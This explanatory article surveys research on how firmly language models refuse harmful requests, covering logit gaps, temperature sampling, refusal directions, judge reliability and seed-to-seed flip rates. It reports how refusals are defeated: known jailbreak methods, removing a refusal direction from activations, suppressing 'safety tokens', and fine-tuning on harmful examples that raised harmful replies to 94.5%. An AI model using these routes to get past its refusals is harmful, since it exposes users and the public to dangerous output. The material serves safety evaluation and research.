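# How close refusals sit to the decision boundary in trained language models

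## What does it mean for a refusal to be close to a decision boundary?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer requests and refuse some of them. For example, they usually refuse with a short apology when a user asks how to make a bomb. Developers and outside testers test this behavior by sending a list of harmful requests and counting the refusals.

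A count of refusals doesn't measure how firm each one was. A model may refuse a request so firmly that no ordinary chance variation would change the reply, or it may refuse once and answer on the next attempt because the software drew a different random number. A refusal is close to a decision boundary if a different random number would have reversed it. To say how close it is, we need to look at how a model produces a reply.

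### From scores to words

A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it processes the whole conversation so far, including the part of the reply it has already written, and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

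$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A temperature below 1 stretches the differences between logits, so the leading token gains; a temperature above 1 shrinks them, and unlikely tokens come up more often. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The seed is the number that fixes the random draws, so the same seed and settings should reproduce the same reply. Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token. Because softmax puts all the probability on that token as $T$ approaches zero, people also call it temperature zero.

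For refusals the first few draws matter most, since the opening words become part of the text that the model then continues. Those openings are remarkably uniform. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, looked at 91 greedy refusals of harmful requests by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and 87 of them began "I'm sorry, but I". (Whether so early a commitment makes the safety training shallow is a separate question.)

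### How training teaches a model to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of requests and good replies, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that define it, to make each good reply more probable. If some of the pairs match a harmful request with a refusal, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that if refusal pairs make up about 5% of the data, that is often enough for the model to reply safely to roughly 95% of toxic prompts.

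This objective sets no minimum distance between refusing and complying. The training signal also weakens as the refusal becomes more likely. The upward push on a single token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's current probability, so a refusal opener that already has a probability of 99.9% gets almost no further push.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. A grader scores the model's own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally used this training to teach models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. The resulting behavior could be brittle. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics but refused a slightly blunter wording that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the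 reward to the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, and the model learned a third option, which was to give general guidance without operational detail. "Refuse or comply" is therefore a simplification for newer models, but it is still workable if somebody specifies which replies count as refusals.

### The refusal margin and where to measure it

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) treats a model's refusal behaviour on a request as the probability that it refuses. The decision boundary is then the set of points where that probability is one half. The refusal margin is how much must change before a refusal becomes compliance.

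The literature uses "boundary" more loosely than this. *Safety for Whom?* uses "refusal boundary" only for pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share a topic and differ only in intent. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) also describes refusal as a local decision boundary, but examines it by rewording the prompt. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses "boundary cases" for cases where a model's behaviour varies, and counted 75 of them for GPT-5.2 against 32 to 38 for Claude models. This last usage is closest to the refusal margin, which is defined for one request in one fixed wording. Something other than the request or its wording varies, and there are four main candidates for what that is.

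**Output scores.** The most direct measure is the logit gap, the score of refusal tokens minus the score of compliance tokens at one position in the reply. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) computes it at the first token from two lists of openers, with "I'm", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" among the refusals and "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly" among the compliant ones:

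$$G = \log \sum_{t \in \text{refusal}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \text{compliance}} e^{z_t}$$

The softmax denominator is the same for both lists and cancels, so at temperature 1 $G$ is exactly the logarithm of the odds that the reply opens with a refusal token rather than a compliance token. The boundary is at $G = 0$, where the two are equally likely. The measure's accuracy depends on how well the lists distinguish refusals from compliant answers. They did this well in the audio study, where all 300 refusals by one model opened with "I'm" and none of its 180 compliant answers began with "I". Howard and colleagues matched the openings of greedy replies against known refusal phrases and missed 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals and under 3% of those by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the missed refusals opened with deflection, pushback or unlisted wording.

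Scoring whole replies avoids the need for lists. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) takes harmless requests that models tend to refuse and subtracts the log-probability of a complete helpful answer from that of a complete refusal. Length distorts this difference. Each extra token multiplies the reply's probability by a number below one, so a long helpful answer can score far below a one-line refusal even when the model would usually help. The paper uses the difference to compare two versions of a model on the same pairs of replies, and it is more useful for that than for locating the boundary.

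**Frequencies.** Without access to logits, a tester can send the same request many times and count how many replies comply. The share that comply estimates the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. If only two outcomes are possible, a compliance rate $p$ at temperature 1 corresponds to a gap of $\ln((1-p)/p)$. Counting works well only near the boundary. Twenty refusals in twenty attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a compliance rate of almost 14%, or a gap of only 1.8.

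**Activations.** At each layer, a model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a refusal direction by taking the difference between the mean activation on harmful instructions, which chat models mostly refuse, and on harmless ones, which they mostly answer. Adding this direction to the activations made models refuse even harmless requests. Adding a chosen vector to activations is called steering, and the amount of steering needed to change a reply is a margin.

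A tester can also fit a boundary to the activations. Howard and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activation at the last token of the prompt. The classifier computes $w \cdot h + b$ for an activation $h$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to examples. Its boundary is the plane where this value is zero, and a request's distance from the plane is $|w \cdot h + b|$ divided by the length of $w$. For each of seven models, the classifier almost perfectly separated the requests the model would refuse under greedy decoding from the rest, scoring at least 0.992, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) similarly projects the activations into fewer dimensions and examines by eye how harmful and harmless prompts cluster. However, a fitted plane may predict the reply well without marking where a push on the activations would change it.

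Finally, one can add random noise to the model's weights, or store them with fewer digits, and record how large the change must be before refusals fail. The safety basin is the region around the weights within which random changes leave refusals intact.

These measures cannot be converted into one another. A logit gap of 5 does not determine how much noise can be added to the weights before the model stops refusing, and a model could in principle have a wide margin on one measure and a narrow margin on another.

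### A worked example with two options

Suppose that a model's reply can open in only two ways, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to compliance, and that the refusal's logit is higher by a gap $g$. Softmax then reduces to

$$P(\text{comply}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{g/T}}$$

| Logit gap | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 4.7% | 18% | 32% |
| 12 | 0 | about 4 in 100 billion | about 6 in a million | 0.25% |

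A tester who takes one reply per request under greedy decoding will record a refusal in both rows. At temperature 1, ten attempts produce at least one compliant reply 87% of the time with a gap of 1.5, but only about 6 times in 100,000 with a gap of 12.

A greedy test shows only the sign of the gap, so it can't detect the thin margins that exist in real models. For each of seven open models, Howard and colleagues took the requests it refused under greedy decoding, some of them harmless, and sampled ten replies per request at temperature 1. Between 3% and 17% of the requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

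Other sampling settings can also hide a thin margin, because many deployments discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Qwen2.5's default settings, for instance, include a top-p of 0.8, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 80%. In the example with a gap of 1.5, the refusal has a probability of 82% at temperature 1, so top-p would remove the compliant option. At temperature 2, the refusal's probability falls to 68%, so the compliant option remains and keeps its full 32%.

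Greedy decoding does not guarantee the same reply every time. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He sent one harmless question to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens" and 8 with "New York". Computers round when they add numbers, the order of addition affects the rounding, and on a shared server the order depends on how many other requests arrive at once. This shifts logits by tiny amounts, which change the chosen token only where the top two are nearly tied. A refusal whose gap is close to zero could change between runs for the same reason.

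Greedy tests are nonetheless common. Arditi and colleagues used greedy decoding for every reply they evaluated, following the advice of a standard benchmark. Greedy decoding removes most of the random variation, which helps when comparing methods, but it is a poor match for how people use commercial models. Anthropic's API reference for its older models gives a default temperature of 1.0 and warns that even 0 is not fully deterministic. Some newer models don't let developers change the temperature. A developer in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, posted an error message stating that only the default value of 1 works, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that the model ignores.

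### Why a refusal rate is not a margin

Two models can each refuse 90% of the time over a set of 100 requests but differ in how close those requests are to the decision boundary. If the first model always refuses 90 of the requests and always answers the other 10, none of them is near its boundary. If the second refuses each request nine times in ten, every request has a gap of about 2.2.

Real models show the same disconnect in milder form. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Qwen3 8B refused most often, in 92.5% of replies, but its verdict changed at least once on 27.7% of requests. Gemma 3 12B refused least often, in 78.5% of replies, yet it was the most consistent of the four models, with a verdict that changed on only 18.4% of requests.

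### Test requests and judges

Most measurements draw their harmful requests from the same few public collections. After removing near-duplicates, Larsen used 876 requests, 491 from AdvBench (2023) and 385 from HarmBench (2024). JailbreakBench (2024) has 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart. Researchers built these sets largely to test ways of defeating refusals, but a study of margins can send the requests unaltered, as Larsen did.

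A judge, which can be a person or a program, must then label each reply. The crudest judge searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues used one, noted that it does not measure whether a reply is coherent or harmful, and added Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Larsen used a general-purpose language model to sort replies into refusal, partial answer and compliance. Howard and colleagues took the majority vote of three specialised models and compared it with people's labels on 50 replies. The vote matched the human majority on 45. In the other five cases, the models labelled the reply a refusal but most of the people did not.

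The judge affects a measured margin more than a refusal rate, because replies near the boundary are often hedged, and hedged replies are the hardest to label. A flip is a change of verdict on an unchanged request, so the number of flips depends on how the judge separates the labels. With three labels, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped across Larsen's four models. This fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. Some flips come from the judge alone. In Larsen's data, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy replies to each of 154 requests, and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels on 9 of them. For Llama 3.1 this happened on 1 request in 643. The judge ran at temperature 1, so its label for a borderline reply could change from one run to the next.

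## How large is the gap between refusing and complying in the output scores?

Labelling replies takes time, and the labels are least reliable near the boundary. A tester who can read a model's logits avoids much of this work, because one pass over the request gives the scores for the reply's first token. But the tester must then decide which tokens or replies count as refusing and which count as complying. Researchers have made this choice in several ways, so the gaps they report are different quantities.

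### Three ways to compute the gap

The simplest gap compares two tokens at the first position of the reply. With $R$ as a list of refusal openers and $C$ as a list of compliance openers, it is the best refusal score minus the best compliance score:

$$G_{\text{best}} = \max_{t \in R} z_t - \max_{t \in C} z_t$$

Pooling all the openers on each list, as the audio study did, gives a similar number. If the longer list has $n$ tokens, pooling moves the gap by at most $\ln n$, or about 2.8 for a list of 16. That could reverse the sign of a gap of 1.5 but not of a gap of 12.

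*Steering to Say No* (2026), a study of models that accept images as well as text, uses a variant that needs no list of compliance tokens. The score is the log-odds of the refusal tokens against every other token in the vocabulary, $\log \frac{P_R}{1 - P_R}$, where $P_R$ is the total probability of the refusal tokens. Any refusal that opens with a word not on the refusal list therefore counts as compliance.

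Gaps at the first token ignore the rest of the reply. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, introduced a method called Temporal Logit Observability, which recomputes the gap at every step. It uses 26 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", "policy" and "illegal", and 21 compliance phrases, such as "Certainly", "Step 1" and "Tutorial". The software splits the phrases into tokens and averages the ten highest logits from each list. The paper subtracts refusal from compliance; with the sign reversed to match the other gaps here, the value at step $t$ is

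$$G_t = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{v \in \text{top 10 of } R} z_{t,v} \; - \; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{v \in \text{top 10 of } C} z_{t,v}$$

Averages of logits have no fixed relation to probabilities. Suppose "I" scores 30, the other nine refusal tokens score 10, and all ten compliance tokens score 15. The refusal average is 12, so the gap is −3, which points to compliance. But "I" is more than 300,000 times as likely as the ten compliance tokens combined.

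The remaining definition is the comparison of complete replies in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. For a request $x$, a written refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$ and a written helpful answer $y_{\text{help}}$, it is

$$m(x) = \log p(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x) - \log p(y_{\text{help}} \mid x)$$

On harmless requests, the paper's three models initially scored refusal 0.16 to 0.22 higher than compliance on average. This gap depends on which two replies are compared, because a model that would refuse in quite different words can give the chosen refusal a low probability.

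The gap also depends on the length of the two replies, as the previous section explained. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) corrects for length when scoring refusals by dividing each candidate's log-probability by its number of tokens, then keeps the highest result. Applying the same correction to both replies would reduce the weight of the tokens that determine whether the model refuses. For example, a ten-token refusal whose first token has a probability of 1% and whose other tokens have 99% each has an average log-probability of −0.47 per token. A 200-token helpful answer whose first token has a probability of 99% and whose other tokens have 60% each averages −0.51. The refusal scores higher, although the model would begin it only once in a hundred attempts.

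### Where word lists go wrong

Models differ in the words they use to open their replies. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that Llama-3.1-8B's refusals open with "I", while Qwen3-8B's open with "I" or "As". The opening words of compliant replies are harder to list. Llama's non-refusals most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%), which a list built around "Sure" and "Certainly" could easily omit.

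The form of the request also affects whether a model refuses. Epifantsev and colleagues took multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security and asked each one with and without its lettered options. With the options, the models almost always chose a letter, even on questions they usually refused without them. A compliant answer then starts with "A" or "B" rather than "Sure", so the gap between the scores for "Sorry" and "Sure" does not measure the choice between refusing and complying.

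Longer openers are more specific but cover fewer refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" as its refusal score for Llama-3.2-3B and checked it against full replies to 11,000 prompts. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals. On a balanced sample, the score had an AUC of 0.764, where 0.5 is chance. A randomly chosen refused prompt therefore scored higher than a randomly chosen answered prompt 76.4% of the time.

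The word that refuses may also come several tokens into the reply. Howard and colleagues traced ten refusals by Qwen2.5-7B token by token, and found that "sorry" was the third token and the start of the refusal, such as "cannot", was the seventh. A first-token gap for this model therefore mostly measures the score of "I", which separates refusals from helpful replies only if the helpful replies start with a different token.

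Even with fixed lists and a single formula, the gap does not rank models by how often they refuse. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* reports the average first-token gap and the refusal rate on harmful spoken requests for five models:

| Model | Average gap | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 13.12 | 83% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | 100% |
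| Voxtral-Mini | 4.08 | 60% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.97 | 68% |

The odds of one token against another mean the same thing in every model, but the listed tokens may account for more of the refusals in one model than in another. An average also hides how much the gap varies between requests, so a model with very large gaps on most requests and negative gaps on the rest can have a higher average than a model that narrowly refuses everything.

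Comparisons within a model look more promising. In four of the five models, the researchers removed one direction from the activations at a single layer, which lowered the first-token gap by 5.6 to 7.7. Subtracting these drops from the averages in the table leaves Ultravox at 5.4 and DeSTA2.5 at 2.2, both still on the refusal side. Only 10% of Ultravox's refusals and none of DeSTA2.5's turned into harmful answers. The same subtraction puts Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral-Mini slightly below zero, and 75% and 49% of their refusals, respectively, turned into harmful answers. These results are roughly what we would expect if the boundary were at zero, but the averages and the drops come from separate runs, so the match is only suggestive.

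### How safety training changes the gap

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, measured the gap between the scores of the best refusal token and the best compliance token before and after safety training in three small model families. Training widened the gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of 520 harmful requests. The median gap after training varied widely between models, at 1.5, 12.7 and 14.8. At temperature 1, a gap of 1.5 makes the refusal token about 4.5 times as likely as the compliance token, while a gap of 14.8 makes it 2.7 million times as likely.

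In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of the model produce the change. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's activation separately. Both add their output to the activation that passes through the model. They converted this activation into token scores before and after each addition and measured how much the pooled gap changed, which shows how far that attention block or MLP pushed the model toward refusal words. They then subtracted the average push on harmless requests from the average push on harmful ones to exclude any general preference for refusal words.

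They did this for 18 pairs of base and trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. After training, the total push from the MLPs was stronger in all 18 pairs, and the push from attention was stronger in 12. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive push before training and 64% after. However, linear classifiers were no better at telling harmful from harmless requests in the trained models than in the base models. The base models' activations already contained that information, and training mainly strengthened the connection between it and refusal words.

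Training's effect on the MLPs was fairly specific to refusal words. Weng and colleagues compared the MLPs' push toward refusal words with their push toward 16 matched sets of other words, and the ratio rose from 1.10 to 4.20 after training. In the original comparison, only the trained models read each request inside a chat format, but the increase remained in all six pairs that the researchers retested with identical input.

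The same measurements show that in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the gap is best measured at the start of the visible answer. In six Qwen models, the MLPs' push toward refusal on harmful requests stayed weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning. It then jumped to a median of 16.8 at the start of the visible answer, compared with 13.9 at the same point with reasoning switched off. Measuring the gap at the first token of the reasoning would probably miss most of the refusal signal.

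### Following the gap through a reply

Park and colleagues tested their step-by-step gap on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2). They combined each model with three known ways of defeating refusals, which gave 12 conditions, and collected greedy replies to 60 harmful requests in each. Llama Guard 3, which they used as the judge, classified 285 of the 720 replies as complying.

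The gap separated these replies from the other 435 early on. Its AUC was 0.680 before the first token, 0.723 when averaged over the first three tokens and 0.771 over the first five. Averaging over the whole reply gave 0.758, so waiting longer did not help. A simple keyword check for refusals scored 0.748, so the gap is useful more for its speed than its accuracy.

The results differ greatly between models, which the pooled figures don't show. Over the first five tokens, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.96 in the three Llama conditions, although the two highest values are based on only three and five compliant replies. In the three Qwen conditions, it was between 0.52 and 0.63, not much better than chance.

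The sign of the gap predicted the outcome poorly, so a gap of zero does not mark the decision boundary on this measure. Before the first token, the average gap favoured compliance in all 12 conditions, including three in which only 5% to 8% of replies complied. When averaged over the whole reply, the gap favoured compliance in 92.3% of the replies that complied, but also in 49.7% of those that did not.

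Nor do the raw values have the same scale everywhere. Before the first token, the average lean toward compliance was between 0.6 and 4.4 in the Llama conditions and between 7.1 and 12.0 in the Qwen conditions. Park and colleagues therefore place each value between two reference points from the same condition:

$$\text{relative position} = \frac{M_{\text{complied}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{harmless}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}$$

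Here $M$ is the average gap over compliant replies, all replies to harmful requests, or replies to harmless requests in the same format. A value of 0 means that the compliant replies resemble the average reply to a harmful request, and 1 means that they resemble replies to harmless ones. This makes conditions easier to compare, but the value shrinks toward zero as the compliance rate rises, because compliant replies then make up most of the harmful average. The value also describes only cases where the model complied, so it doesn't measure the margin when the model refused.

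To check the gap against the models' internals, the researchers computed a refusal direction at a middle layer and tracked each reply's position along it. Over the first few tokens, the correlation between the two measures had the expected sign in 10 of the 12 conditions, and both exceptions were on Qwen. The correlations were 0.70 to 0.79 on Llama but as weak as 0.14 on Mistral. Over the full reply on Qwen, position along the refusal direction predicted compliance with an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.551 for the gap. Qwen's activations evidently held information about the outcome that the word lists did not capture.

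Park and colleagues also used the gap to stop replies early. If the gap has not favoured refusal at any of the first five tokens, the software replaces the reply with a standard refusal. This cut the share of compliant replies from 39.6% to 13.1%. It caused no false alarms on plain harmless requests, but it stopped 46.0% of replies to harmless requests in the same formats as the altered harmful ones. A version that also checks the gap before the first token stopped only 12.6% of those replies, but it reduced compliance by 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5.

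It is odd that the rule raised no false alarms on plain requests. The rule stops any reply that doesn't lean toward refusal within five tokens, and there is no reason for an ordinary answer to a harmless question to do so. If the software applied the rule as stated, the gap must have favoured refusal early in every one of these answers. The word lists may be responsible, since splitting phrases into tokens lets common fragments count as evidence. In one of the altered formats, the average gap favoured refusal even for harmless requests in three of the four models. A different list or style of answer could therefore change the false-alarm rate considerably.

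The method also needs scores for all the listed tokens, which many commercial services do not provide. When the researchers kept only the 20 highest-scoring tokens at each step on Llama, just 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens remained. The resulting gap had almost no correlation with the gap computed from all the listed tokens.

### Which tokens carry the refusal

Researchers wrote most of these lists by hand. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, derived one by comparing a trained model with its base version. They collected replies by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to harmful questions and ran both models over the same text. At each step $t$, they recorded how much more probable the trained model made every token $v$, and then averaged over requests $x$ and steps:

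$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\,p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\right]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the reply up to that step. They called the 50 tokens with the largest differences safety tokens. The top ten were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Most of these are ordinary words that happen to appear in the model's standard refusals. "Sorry" is missing from the ten, perhaps because the base model also expects it once a reply has begun with "I'm".

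Wang and colleagues then changed the scores of these 50 safety tokens in Qwen2.5-7B, their name for the base version, as it answered harmful requests. Unmodified, the model gave harmful replies 33.5% of the time. Adding 5 to the logits of the safety tokens at every step, which multiplies their odds against any other token by about 148, reduced this to 0.5%. Adding 5 to random tokens left it at 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens raised it to 41.5%, compared with 34.0% for blocking random ones.

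In this experiment, boosting the tokens almost eliminated harmful replies, but blocking them raised the rate of harmful replies by only eight percentage points, so the model usually avoided a harmful answer without them. The boosting result may overstate the tokens' effect, because a model that keeps favouring "I", "cannot" and commas could produce garbled text, which a judge that checks only for harm would pass as safe.

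The same tokens' scores fall when later training undoes refusals. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the trained Qwen model on school mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. As training progressed, the average probability of the safety tokens on harmful requests fell, along with the share of safe replies. The tokens' average logits also dropped sharply at each of the first four positions of the reply, where refusals normally begin. A penalty for departing from the original model's scores on these tokens slowed the decline. In the main experiment, 500 harmful examples among 5,000 raised the rate of harmful replies on HarmBench from 7.0% to 94.5%.

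The fall in probability shows that the safety tokens' scores dropped relative to those of other tokens. The fall in logits alone would not prove that the gap between refusing and complying had narrowed, because softmax depends only on differences and every token's score could have dropped equally. The researchers did not measure the gap between safety tokens and compliance openers, so the results don't show how much of the lost probability went to compliance openers.

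## How often does the same request get both a refusal and an answer?

Sampling repeated replies to the same request directly shows the behavior that a logit gap predicts. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and collected 20 replies per request from each model, for a total of 70,080. The replies came from five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). The models had no system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), and the software did not discard unlikely tokens before sampling.

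### The stability index

For each request, Larsen counted how many of the 20 replies received each label and divided the largest count by the total:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refusal}},\, n_{\text{partial}},\, n_{\text{compliance}})}{20}$$

This Safety Stability Index is 1 if every reply gets the same label and about a third if the labels split evenly. A request counts as unstable if its index is below 0.8, which means that fewer than 16 of its 20 replies get the same label. The index measures consistency rather than safety, so a request that the model always answers also scores 1.

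Depending on the model, 18.4% to 27.7% of requests flipped at least once, but only 6.7% to 12.0% were unstable. Most requests that flipped therefore got the same verdict in a clear majority of replies and the opposite verdict in only a few. The flip rate also depends on how many replies the tester collects. If a model has a 5% chance of complying in each reply, the request will flip 23% of the time in five replies and 64% in twenty.

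Part of the variation comes from mixing temperatures. The next table keeps the temperature fixed and gives the share of requests whose label changed across the five seeds:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

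The average rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, with about half of the rise coming before 0.3. In the earlier two-option example, a request has an even chance of flipping within five replies if its gap is about 0.6 at temperature 0.3, or 1.9 at temperature 1. Many of the requests that flipped at 0.3 were therefore probably very close to the boundary, at least at the point in the reply where refusal and compliance diverged.

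Larsen also used Llama 3.1 to estimate how many replies a tester needs per request. One reply matched the majority label of all 20 replies for 92.5% of requests, three replies for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed and the reference was the majority label across five seeds, one reply matched it 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding but 90.3% at temperature 1. Three replies at temperature 1 raised this to 94.8%. Larsen recommends one reply per request for greedy tests, three at low temperatures, more at high temperatures, and ten for tests that mix temperatures.

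These figures are somewhat optimistic because the smaller samples come from the same replies that define the reference. The majority label may also be the wrong thing to measure. If a model fully answers a request for dangerous instructions in six of 20 replies and refuses in the other 14, the majority label is "refusal", which leaves out the six answers. A tester looking for rare failures needs many more replies than one who wants the majority label.

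### How much depends on the judge?

The flip rate depends on which model judges the replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 32% when Llama 3.1 70B labelled the replies and 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku did. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the 35,005 replies that both labelled, with a kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In most of their disagreements, Claude labelled a reply as a partial answer or compliance and the Llama judge labelled it as a refusal. This happened 2,520 times, and the reverse happened 203 times.

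When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Only part of this drop comes from judge error, because judges disagree on borderline replies, and removing those also removes real changes in the models' behaviour.

Even rare judge errors can produce many false flips. If a judge mislabelled one reply in 100 at random, 18% of the requests that a model always refuses would appear to flip at least once in 20 replies. The Claude judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama 3.1 replies and to 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 replies. Judge noise is therefore a small part of the result for Llama but may be a substantial part for Qwen 2.5, depending on how much the errors cluster on a few borderline replies.

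A judge can also err consistently, which changes the measured compliance rate without necessarily causing flips. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the effect as a formula. If $\alpha$ is the true compliance rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of compliant replies that the judge catches and FPR is the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as compliant. Suppose that a judge catches 90% of compliant replies and wrongly counts 10% of refusals. If the model really complies 2% of the time, the measured rate will be 11.6%, and nearly all of it will be error. Some judges are much worse than this. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that a judge built to detect successful attacks flagged 61% to 70% of replies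 to plainly harmless requests.

### How many requests get a full answer and an outright refusal?

With three labels, a flip can be between refusal and partial answer, between partial answer and compliance, or between refusal and compliance. The earlier two-label results help separate these cases. When partial answers counted as compliance, 17.8% of requests flipped, and these are the requests that got at least one outright refusal and at least one other reply. When partial answers counted as refusals, 11.4% flipped, and these got at least one full answer and at least one other reply. Together, the two groups make up the 24.9% that flipped under three labels. The requests in both groups, which got at least one outright refusal and at least one full answer, are therefore 17.8 + 11.4 − 24.9, or 4.3%, of all requests.

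| Labels among the 20 replies | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Refusals and partial answers only | 13.5% |
| Partial and full answers only | 7.1% |
| Refusals and full answers, with or without partial ones | 4.3% |

On average, about 38 of the 876 requests got both an outright refusal and a full answer from the same model, a much smaller share than the headline figure suggests. The 7.1% in the middle row never got an outright refusal, so they provide little evidence about how firmly the models refuse. The largest group moved between refusing and giving some information with warnings. How serious that is depends on what the partial answers contained, which the labels don't record.

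### Thin margins and unclear rules

The instability is concentrated in requests for copyrighted material. Larsen sorted the requests into topics by keyword and found 112 of this kind, with an average stability index of 0.568. Of these, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking requests, 20% of 30 misinformation requests and none of 15 self-harm requests. Copyright requests clearly make up a large share of the unstable total, but the exact share is uncertain because the figures for copyright, hacking and misinformation alone add up to about 132 unstable requests, while the study's overall rate for Llama 3.1 implies only 125.

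For one copyright request, the model refused twice, gave 11 partial answers and complied seven times. The right response isn't obvious, since a model may reasonably quote a few lines of a song, summarise a chapter or decline to reproduce either in full. The judge has to label each of these as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

An unclear rule can produce a thin margin. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on many similar requests for song lyrics, and half of the example replies refuse while the other half comply. The training objective favors matching those proportions, which pushes the probability of refusal toward one half and the logit gap toward zero. More training on the same examples would not widen the margin, because the developers would first have to decide whether the model should refuse these requests.

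Inconsistent responses to hacking requests are harder to explain this way, since many of these requests ask for things that developers plainly want models to refuse. The inconsistency is therefore better evidence of thin margins. Wording explains some of it, though the correlations were weak. Requests with overtly harmful words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable (0.18), and requests with several sentences were slightly less stable (−0.21).

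Not every request in a harmful test set deserves a refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a public set of 160 requests that its creators had written to break the usage policies of AI companies. They judged that, of ten requests in the political activities category, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Other requests in the set asked for tips on using adult dating apps or asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. When a model answers some such requests and refuses others, the mixture may be due more to the test than to the model.

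Larsen did not have people decide which requests should be refused, so we can't tell exactly how many flips come from narrow margins and how many from unclear rules. Judging by the topic figures, unclear rules seem to account for most of the worst instability. The models also appear to refuse a smaller set of clearly harmful requests by only a narrow margin.

### What happens to the average when temperature rises?

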